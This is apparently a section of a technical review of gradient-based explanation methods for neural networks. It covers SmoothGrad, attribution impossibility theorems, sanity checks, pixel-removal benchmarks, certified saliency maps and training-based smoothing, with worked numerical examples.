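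The individual samples behind the average distinguish the two models. With σ = 0.5, the first model's sampled gradients are all 1, while the second's have a standard deviation of 5. The line C-LIME fits explains all the variation in the first model's outputs but only 7% in the second's. Reporting this spread or fit with the attribution therefore gives information that the average omits, although a line that fits well on average can still be far off at a few points.

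Günther and colleagues propose a stronger addition, in which the provider reports the gradient with a radius r and a number δ, and attests that within distance r of the input the gradient changes by no more than δ per unit of distance. They prove that the gradient alone is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, and that this addition makes it informative. The bound restricts the model throughout a region, so it also restricts outputs at inputs the user may later encounter.

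SmoothGrad's own stability can't replace this attestation, because its Lipschitz constant is at most 0.80·G/σ for every model whose gradient never exceeds G. Quoting that limit therefore doesn't rule out any of these models. The attestation must cover the original model's gradient or give a tighter limit than averaging already guarantees.

The difference between a typical and a universal fact also matters for anchors, which explain a classification by a rule. An anchor might state that applicants with an income above 30,000 and no previous default receive a loan. If the model always follows this rule, the anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. If the rule holds for only 99% of the inputs it covers, the anchor is uninformative for those trees, because they can fit any finite set of random labels within the remaining 1%.

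The user still has to trust whoever makes the attestation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* studies outside auditors who pool many decisions and their explanations to look for contradictions. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries they need. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for auditing or regulation, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

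### Attributions no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees a method's attributions for all the features of one input. The user must choose between two descriptions of how the model responds when a single feature changes by up to δ, such as the output rising or falling with the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large family of methods, no rule for making this choice can guarantee a better result than random guessing.

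The family consists of methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image or the training data. A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

A complete attribution method can give the same result for two models that respond in opposite ways near the input. Let both models have one feature, with the baseline at x = 0 and the explained input at x = 1. The first model is x. The second is 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so a complete method must give both an attribution of 1. But near the input, the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 returns almost exactly these slopes.

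The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, because these methods are not complete. It is stronger than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, because the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about. It requires a set of models that can combine any local behaviour with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, and ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

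Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient can always detect whether a model responds to a feature, provided the changes are smaller than some δ. But they choose one δ for the whole set of models, and this fails if the set contains, for every δ, both a constant and a parabola that is flat at the input but rises substantially within δ. The gradient at the input is zero for both, so it can't tell them apart. A single δ does work if the gradient changes at a limited rate, the same condition that makes gradients informative in Günther and colleagues' framework.

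The experiments covered five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attributions could predict the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with Gaussian samples sometimes did much better, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

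The image tests put the sampling methods at a disadvantage. SmoothGrad used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 in every pixel, well above the usual range, while the correct answer depended on changing a single pixel by at most 0.1. LIME had only 100 samples for images with hundreds or thousands of pixel values. Neither problem explains why the plain gradient also failed. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that their tabular models were simpler, so gradients described their behaviour over larger changes to the input.

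### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model repeatedly and basing the answer on its outputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether raising that feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more. If it does, the output must differ from its starting value over a stretch of at least ε/L, so a query at a random point in the range detects a change with probability at least ε/(Lδ). For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ten queries succeed at least 89% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues' own formula is more optimistic. It doubles the probability per query by counting both sides of a peak, even when the peak lies at the end of the range and only one side can be sampled.

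These queries resemble LIME's samples, but the user keeps all the outputs instead of reducing them to one slope. The method also needs a known limit L, and the number of queries it requires grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries give the user a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output.

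### Replies and related impossibility results

Some researchers responded by giving up the properties the theorem depends on. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason for designing an attribution method whose scores need not add up to the prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) questions the properties themselves and argues that methods that satisfy the usual ones tend to produce similar attributions. A method without these properties falls outside the theorem but can still be unreliable, as the image experiments show for SmoothGrad and LIME.

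*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated models, whereas separate scores for each feature can fail even on very simple models with a single group of correlated features. For example, if the model is the product x1·x2 and the input is (1, 1), setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 1. The averaged gradient is (1, 1) at every sampling width, which predicts a drop of 2 when both are set to zero. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead, so that x1 and x2 could share one attribution of 1.

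Smooth attributions, which change continuously with the input, can fail to show users how to reverse a decision, according to a result by Fokkema and colleagues that Bilodeau and colleagues describe. This happens near points where the best direction of change switches. For |x|, that point is x = 0, where the averaged gradient is zero.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Its argument concerns different models that fit the same data about equally well. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, one training run may produce the model 3·x1 and another the model 3·x2. Averaging around an input correctly gives (3, 0) for the first model and (0, 3) for the second. More samples or a wider neighbourhood would therefore not make the two rankings agree.

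## Does averaging improve explanations or only their appearance?

The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for which pixels the network depends on, so they inspected the maps for a random sample of 200 images. They looked first at coherence, or whether the bright pixels fall on the object rather than the background. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background.

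"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also examined whether a map separates two classes. In a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should highlight the monkey and the map for "spoon" should highlight the spoon. The paper subtracted one class's map from the other's for several images with two objects, and SmoothGrad again looked best.

A method does well on both criteria if it marks what a person would mark. If a classifier recognises gazelles partly by the grass behind them, an accurate map should highlight the grass, but someone judging the map by these criteria would count that as a fault. Inspecting the maps also cannot confirm Smilkov and colleagues' conjecture about why averaging sharpens them.

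### A tidy map from an untrained filter

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked very similar to some of the maps. They also found that the gradient and SmoothGrad act like edge detectors on a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filtering, followed by ReLUs and a sum.

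An even simpler network, with one row of pixels, shows what averaging contributes. Let the score add up every rise in brightness from one pixel to the next:

score = Σ max(0, x(i+1) − x(i))

The gradient for pixel i is a(i−1) − a(i), where a(i) is 1 if the brightness rises from pixel i to the next one and 0 otherwise. Suppose the row is a flat background with an invisible texture of about 0.001, apart from one edge where the brightness rises by 0.5. In the background, the texture determines which ReLUs are on, so the gradient jumps between −1, 0 and 1, and the pixels at the edge do not stand out.

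With σ = 0.1, averaging replaces each a(i) with the probability of a rise between two noisy pixels, Φ(rise/(σ√2)). This probability is about 0.5 in the background and almost 1 at the edge. The averaged gradient is therefore close to 0 everywhere except at the two pixels beside the edge, where it is −0.5 and 0.5.

Averaging has turned speckle into a clean outline, although this network is untrained. The outline correctly describes how the score responds to changes of about 0.1, but a viewer could easily mistake it for evidence that the network has learned an object's shape. The example also suggests why SmoothGrad had its greatest effect on uniform backgrounds. Noise stronger than the texture evens out the pattern of active ReLUs, while a strong texture keeps the pattern fixed and visible in the average.

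### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that do not depend on whether a map looks right. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output back to the input, taking 17 steps for the Inception v3 image classifier. A map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned cannot explain what the network learned. The plain gradient's maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same for every network and dataset tested.

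In the second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images. Both the gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. SmoothGrad's maps therefore depend on what the network has learned as well as on edges in the picture.

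The plain gradient also passed the label test, so the test is no evidence that averaging improves it. Both tests can rule out methods, but they can't rank the ones that pass. Even a method that returned random noise, generated using the network's weights as the seed, would pass both.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the correlation remained much higher, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers.

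Zeros in the input are enough to produce this difference. Suppose 80% of the pixels in an image of a digit are zero, and we multiply the image by two unrelated lists of random gradients. Both products are zero at the same pixels. Their expected rank correlation is 0 if we keep the signs, but 0.98 if we take absolute values. Multiplying SmoothGrad's average by the pixel values, as Smilkov and colleagues did for some of their pictures, can produce the same misleading similarity.

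*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results of the weight test depend on the data. It uses images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and compares a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The results may depend on the data because, in a picture with only one object, a map of the relevant object is hard to distinguish from a map of everything in the picture.

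### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels with the highest attributions contain the information a classifier needs. For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked share with the average colour. They then trained a ResNet-50 classifier from scratch on the altered images, repeating the training five times. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

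Retraining takes a lot of computation, but it greatly changes the measured accuracy. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs lowered the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, while a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the images being unlike its training data, not from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest. The table shows the percentage accuracy when only a tenth of the pixels remain. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, and 84.5% on Food-101, a collection of food photographs.

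| Ranking | Birdsnap, lowest tenth left | Birdsnap, highest tenth left | Food-101, lowest tenth left | Food-101, highest tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

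The columns for the lowest tenth show the main test, where a good ranking gives low accuracy. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, and both did worse than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random, lowering accuracy on ImageNet to 11.1% and 10.4%, compared with 66.8% for the single gradient. Hooker and colleagues conclude that plain SmoothGrad does not improve on a single gradient despite needing much more computation.

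### The signs again

This conclusion depends on how they ranked the pixels. They used signed values for the gradient and SmoothGrad, so a pixel with an attribution of −5 ranked below one with 0. Removing the highest-ranked 90% therefore leaves the pixels with the most negative attributions, which may matter as much as the most positive ones.

The reverse test supports this explanation. On Birdsnap, keeping SmoothGrad's highest tenth of pixels gives 64.6% accuracy and keeping its lowest tenth gives 65.0%, both far above the 37% to 38% for a random tenth. The useful pixels therefore seem to lie at both ends of the ranking. Each end also gives higher accuracy than the same end of the plain gradient's ranking. Averaging may therefore have made the pixels at both ends more informative, although with a signed ranking this counts against it in the main test.

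Signs explain only part of the result. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient, so that the ranking depended only on size, it went from worse than random to slightly better than random. The large gains appeared only when they averaged the squares or took the variance over several noisy copies.

They did not report a ranking by the size of SmoothGrad's signed average, the version people usually see in pictures of ImageNet photographs, so their result for plain SmoothGrad does not test those pictures.

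The name "squared" is also confusing, because *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses "SmoothGrad Squared" for the square of the average, whereas Hooker and colleagues average the squares. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, credit the averaged squares to the 2017 SmoothGrad paper. Hooker and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper does not describe this variant, but that it is the default in the open-source code. Someone who uses the code may therefore not be using the method described in the paper.

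To see how much the order of operations matters, suppose a pixel's gradient is 3 at half of the noisy copies and −3 at the other half:

| Work and version | Order of operations | Score of the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues, ImageNet pictures | Average, then absolute value | 0 |
| Adebayo and colleagues, SmoothGrad | Average, then compare with and without signs | 0 |
| Hooker and colleagues, SmoothGrad | Average, then rank with signs | 0 |
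| *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, SmoothGrad Squared | Average, then square | 0 |
| Hooker and colleagues, SmoothGrad-Squared | Square, then average | 9 |
| Hooker and colleagues, VarGrad | Variance over the copies | 9 |
| Levine and colleagues, scaled SmoothGrad | Absolute value, then rescale, then average | 3 before rescaling |

The two variants that did well in the removal test both give this pixel a high score. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, which makes SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad almost the same. Their scores therefore come mostly from variation in the gradient, which plain SmoothGrad is designed to remove.

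This complicates the idea that the gradient's fluctuation is meaningless. At a single input, the fluctuation is a poor guide to how changing one pixel would affect the output. But removing the pixels where the gradient varies most destroyed most of the information about the class, so the amount of variation must help show where the object is. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both variants tended to remove whole objects, and left explaining this to future research.

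### What the removal test measures

After retraining, the test evaluates a different network from the one being explained. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A perfect explanation would mark only that feature, but once that feature is removed, a retrained network could use the second and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They removed several different shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%, so that a sudden drop in accuracy could reveal when the last redundant copy disappeared.

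Another test used an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features were informative. With the worst possible ranking, retrained accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone, as it should. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look much better than it was.

In photographs, redundancy gives an advantage to rankings that group the removed pixels into solid areas. Suppose a network can recover the content of any 3 by 3 block from just one of its nine pixels. Removing half of the pixels at random destroys only about 0.2% of the blocks, because a block is lost only when all nine of its pixels are removed. Removing half of the image as one solid area destroys almost half of the blocks. A method can therefore score better by producing smoother, more compact maps, even if it is no better at identifying what the network uses. The random and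 edge-filter controls do not account for this. A control that removed random solid areas would show how much of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad comes from compactness.

Compactness may also help explain why the order of the methods reverses when only the highest-ranked tenth of pixels is kept. Accuracy on Birdsnap is then 64.6% for plain SmoothGrad and 55.3% for SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues consider this reverse test a poor way to distinguish methods because most of the accuracies are close together, but the differences are large at a tenth of the pixels.

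*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also objects that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues. If a map follows the outline of a bird, the gaps left by the removed pixels could reveal the bird's shape. The gaps may also reflect the original network's prediction, since they come from its gradients. Such cues could explain how a network trained on a tenth of the pixels came within two percentage points of its accuracy on whole photographs. This makes high accuracies hard to interpret, but it makes the results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad more convincing, because accuracy collapsed there despite any help from the gaps.

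The removal test did not include LIME. The test requires each method to explain every training image, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million of them. With LIME's default of 1,000 samples per image, the explanations alone would take about 1.3 billion runs of the model.

### Changes designed to alter the map

Another way to test an explanation method is to search for the small change to an input that most alters its explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, did this for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. They limited how much each pixel value could change and required the predicted class to stay the same.

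When each pixel value in 512 ImageNet photographs was randomly changed by 8 units, on what is normally a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Deliberate changes altered the maps much more. After one such change, the network still correctly classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but the brightest part of the map had moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

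Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility partly to the large number of pixels. In a model of the form g(w·x), where the weight vector w has length 1, changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,000 equal weights, this is about 387ε, while changing each pixel by ε in a random direction typically moves w·x by about ε.

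But that model alone can't reproduce their results. Its gradient is always w multiplied by a single number, and they rescaled every map to make its scores add up to 1, so the rescaled map would never change. The ranking of pixels can change only if the model has at least two sets of weights whose relative influence depends on the input, as a network with several ReLUs does.

They stress that each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own input, so the fragility is a property of the network. They did not test SmoothGrad, but in the attacks described earlier, Wang and colleagues found it more stable than the plain gradient on most measures.

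The general stability guarantee for SmoothGrad is too weak to explain that result. Changing all 150,000 colour values by 8 out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 12. With σ = 0.1 or 0.2, the neighbourhoods around the original and altered images have practically no overlap, so the guarantee allows the two averages to be completely different. It starts to limit their difference only when the images are within a distance of about σ. For σ = 0.1, this means changing every colour value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

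### Certified maps

Levine and colleagues derived a certificate for individual images. It guarantees that at least a certain number of the K highest-scoring pixel values stay in the top K after any change to the image of length ρ or less. The certificate requires each noisy copy's scores to lie between 0 and 1, so they take the scores' absolute values and divide by the largest before averaging.

Suppose two pixel values have average scores p and q. The first must still rank at least as high as the second after the change if

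Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ q

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, with ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, a pixel value with an average score of 0.9 is certain to stay above any that scored less than about 0.75. The condition compares expected scores, so an actual certificate must also allow for sampling error.

For a standard ImageNet photograph with 50 copies, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.395 for each average. One pixel value would need to exceed another by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1, which makes the certificate useless. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduced the allowance to 0.031. Even then, averages of absolute or squared gradients had almost none of their top K certified. For squared gradients, the largest certified share was 0.023%.

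Sparsified SmoothGrad converts the values in each gradient to ones and zeros before averaging. For example, the largest tenth of the absolute values become 1 and the rest become 0. A pixel value's final score is then the share of noisy copies in which it was in the top tenth. This spreads the scores out, because one extreme gradient no longer sets the scale for all the others, and it gives useful certificates on ImageNet. However, the map loses the sign and size of each gradient.

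The certified changes are very small. Levine and colleagues' main ImageNet results use ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is enough to change one colour value by about 8 steps out of 255. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed every colour value to change by that much at once, and the total length of such a change is about 400 times the certified one.

Levine and colleagues also attacked the methods directly, using larger changes to CIFAR-10 images. A slightly relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad was significantly more robust than SmoothGrad and about as robust as averaged squares. But a robust map is not necessarily accurate, since a map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would receive the best possible certificate.

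### Several measures at once

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) evaluated the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG11) and a transformer (PVT). Their main comparison had five measures, including infidelity, max-sensitivity and a test on mosaics of several photographs, where the location of the relevant object is known. The mosaic test comes closer to ground truth than Smilkov and colleagues' inspection, although a network may still rely on something outside the relevant photograph.

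The experiments tested a replacement for the gradient, called the pullback, which keeps each layer's current weights and gates but ignores how the gates change with the input. For ReLUs, it also replaces the on-off factor in the backward pass with a gradual one. The experiments used the pullback in four existing methods, including SmoothGrad, without changing how those methods sample. It improved scores in 46 of the 60 combinations of method, measure and network. Methods using it had the best average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of measure and network, so SmoothGrad with ordinary gradients could have come first in at most two.

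The benchmark and the method that scored best on it come from the same researchers, but the benchmark's breadth makes it harder to argue that averaging ordinary gradients is the best available explanation of an image classifier. It does not overturn the removal test, because the two measure different properties. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output, so the sign matters. If a pixel's gradient is −3 at every noisy copy, SmoothGrad gives −3, which correctly predicts that raising the pixel's value lowers the output. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9, which wrongly predicts a rise. The removal test supports using the squared version to find the region that contains the information, but the signed average is better for predicting the effect of a particular change.

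## Can gradients be made steady without sampling around the input?

SmoothGrad makes explanations steadier without changing the model, but each explanation usually takes about 50 gradients. Researchers have also tried to get steady gradients by training a smoother model, altering the backward pass, and adding noise to the model's weights. These approaches differ in how much computation they need and in whether the result still explains the model that made the prediction.

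### Noise during training

In the 2017 paper that introduced SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues also added random noise to the training images of a digit classifier and of Inception. They then made maps with and without noise at explanation time. Judging by eye, they found that noise in training alone made the maps cleaner, and that noise at both stages gave the most coherent maps of the four combinations.

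For a model that learns by minimising squared error, we can work out what the training noise does. If y is the correct output for x, the average loss over noisy copies is

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] = (f_σ(x) − y)² + variance of f(x + ε)

Training therefore fits the smoothed model to the data and also penalises variation in the output over the neighbourhood. For a linear model with weights w, this variance is σ²‖w‖², so training shrinks any weight that does not help to fit the data. Averaging at explanation time does not change those weights.

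The same penalty hardly affects a fast ripple. With σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.01005 for x + 0.01·sin(500x) and 0.01 for the straight line. Averaging gradients at that width, however, removes the ripple completely. The effects of the two kinds of noise may add up because they remove different things, although Smilkov and colleagues did not test this. They suggest penalising the size of the derivatives directly, which would target the ripple because it adds far more to the mean squared gradient than to the output.

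### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Instead of adding random noise, adversarial training searches for the pixel changes, within a fixed limit, that most increase the network's error on each batch of images, then trains the network on the altered images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines this with a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps, averaging over neighbouring positions in one image rather than over neighbouring inputs. The block applies a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter to each map, mixes the results with learned weights and adds them to the original maps.

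Their theoretical argument concerns a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)·w. When the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by |H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)|·‖w‖. The mean value theorem bounds the difference in H′ by the largest curvature of H times the change in w·x, which is at most ‖w‖·‖x′ − x‖. So

change in the gradient ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Low curvature and small weights therefore make the gradient steady. The bound does not cover a ReLU, whose slope jumps at the kink. Bhusal and colleagues also do not prove that adversarial training lowers the curvature of a deep network. In this model the gradient always points along w, so the map can become brighter or darker but keeps the same pattern.

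Bhusal and colleagues tested convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST, small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They measured input-side stability by adding Gaussian noise that didn't change the predicted class, then comparing the structure of the maps before and after. Ordinary networks were the least stable on all three datasets. Adversarial training improved stability, and the blurring block improved it further, most clearly on Imagenette. Adversarial training also concentrated the plain gradient on fewer pixels. Its Gini index, which is 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution, rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on FMNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette.

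Output-side stability became worse. The measure, relative output stability, searches nearby inputs with the same predicted class for the largest value of

relative change in the attributions / change in the class scores

Lower values are better. The table gives this measure for the plain gradient, along with each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
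|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| FMNIST | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring recovered most of the loss on FMNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network had the best value on every dataset. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the blurred network's value as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. Lower is better, so only 4.16 is better than the ordinary network's 4.25.

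The ratio can get worse even when the maps change less. Suppose a small change to an image alters the map by 10% and the class scores by 1, which gives a ratio of 0.1. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 5% and 0.25, the map is steadier, but the ratio doubles to 0.2. The measure also divides each pixel's change in attribution by its original attribution, which penalizes sparse maps because many of their attributions are close to zero. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. At least part of the reported trade-off may therefore come from the measure.

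Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision, without saying which network each came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students rated the sufficiency of the explanation at 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. They rated their trust in the classification at 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, so they trusted the ordinarily trained network least, although it is the most accurate of the three on ordinary images. Shown all three maps side by side, 58% found the blurred network's map the most comprehensible. The ratings measure how convincing people find the maps, not whether the maps help anyone predict what the network will do.

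The study did not include SmoothGrad, so it cannot show whether training or sampling gives steadier maps. It also did not include a network with blurring but no adversarial training, which would have isolated the effect of the block.

Training a network to have steadier gradients moves the extra computation from each explanation to the training stage. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on 70,000 batches of 128 images, and a 40-step search for each batch adds about 360 million gradients. SmoothGrad with 50 copies would need that many extra gradients for about seven million explanations. After training, each explanation takes one backward pass.

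### Why retraining cannot explain a deployed model

Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, then trains a smoother model to explain the refusal. The new gradient describes the new model, which wasn't used to make the decision. The two models may also give different answers. The CIFAR-10 accuracies above imply that the adversarially trained network disagrees with the ordinary one on at least 10.4% of the test images. On Imagenette, the blurred network must disagree with the ordinary one on at least 29.7%.

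Even if two models agree on a prediction, they may rely on different features, as 3·x1 and 3·x2 do when x1 equals x2. Bhusal and colleagues compared maps only on images that all three networks classified correctly, which makes the comparison fair but does not show that the networks reached their answers in the same way. Retraining is useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the smoother model and accept its accuracy, but explaining a decision already made requires a method that leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

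### Softer gates

In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) keep the weights but replace each ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which rounds off the kink. A larger β makes the bend sharper. In the two-feature model at (1, 0.9), softplus with β = 3.6 gives x2 a gradient of 0.41 in a single backward pass, close to SmoothGrad's 0.42 for σ = 0.5.

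The output also changes, from 3.0 to 3.15. With β = 100, as in the earlier example of a smoothed ReLU, the output barely changes, but the slope still climbs from 0.27 to 0.73 as z goes from −0.01 to 0.01. Softplus has a maximum curvature of β/4, which is 25 here and 0.9 for β = 3.6. Choosing β therefore involves the same kind of compromise as choosing σ. In a deep network, every later layer also receives altered values, and Satkiewicz and colleagues point out that this can change the predictions.

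Their own method, Semantic Pullbacks, avoids the problem by applying its gradual on-off factor only in the backward pass. That factor is Φ(z/τ), the probability that the ReLU would be on if normal noise with standard deviation τ were added to its input z. For max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values, the method splits the backward signal among all of them, giving larger values larger shares. In the two-feature model with τ = 0.5, x2 gets 0.42 with no sampling error, and the output stays at 3.0.

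That exact match depends on having only one ReLU. Suppose we rewrite the second term as max(0, max(0, x2 − 1)). The model computes the same outputs, so its gradient and SmoothGrad attributions do not change. But the outer ReLU now receives 0 and contributes a factor of Φ(0) = 0.5, which lowers the attribution of x2 from 0.42 to 0.21. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore get different explanations. The error arises because the method treats the ReLUs as independent, although here they always switch together. Satkiewicz and colleagues state this assumption and describe the result as an approximation.

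The approximation takes little computation, and in convolutional networks it is very steady. The table gives the times they report for ten images and their max-sensitivity values, which they divide by the size of the original explanation. A value of 0.12 means small changes to the image altered the explanation by up to 12%.

| Method | Time, ResNet-50 | Max-sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Max-sensitivity, VGG11 | Max-sensitivity, PVT |
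|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.06 s | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Soft pullback | 0.10 s | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.6 s | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad with soft pullbacks | 4.1 s | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

On ResNet-50, the soft pullback was about five times steadier than SmoothGrad and 27 times faster. Combining it with sampling made it less steady, probably because this reintroduced sampling error. On the transformer PVT, which has no hard gates to soften, the pullback was no steadier than the plain gradient, and only sampling helped.

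The temperature τ, like σ, has to suit the network. On ResNet-50, lowering the ReLU temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 raised infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5, which was still better than the plain gradient's 83.3.

PullbackAscent changes the image in the direction of the pullback, usually in five steps, and presents the total change as the explanation. On each network, it had the lowest infidelity of all the methods tested. It can also make an ostrich's neck and eyes appear in photographs that contain no ostrich. Such a picture shows what the network associates with "ostrich" rather than why it classified the original photograph as it did.

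### Stricter gates

Kim and colleagues' Rectified Gradient makes the ReLU gates stricter instead of softer. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's activity by the gradient arriving from above and passes the gradient on only if the product exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the products in that layer, the 98th in their main comparison of pictures. The final map multiplies the gradient that reaches each pixel by the pixel's value.

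A linear example from Kim and colleagues shows what the rule discards. The score is a1 + 10·a2 − 100·a3 + 1000·a4, plus a constant, and the four units have activities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying each activity by its weight gives contributions of 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the rule passes only the highest product, the explanation keeps a2 and drops a3, which has by far the largest effect on the score. Kim and colleagues intend this, because they want to show evidence for the predicted class. But the plain gradient of a linear model is already exact, so the rule replaces a complete description with a partial one.

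With a threshold of zero, the method equals Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little when a network's weights were randomised, and a theoretical analysis found that it partly reconstructs the image. Kim and colleagues reply that the analysis does not cover their method, since its thresholds vary between layers and its products do not follow the Gaussian distribution that the proof assumes. Their argument shows that the proof does not apply, but the method may still partly reconstruct the image. They also report that thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentiles gave almost the same maps as Guided Backpropagation, because most activities are zero. Any advantage over Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on a high threshold.

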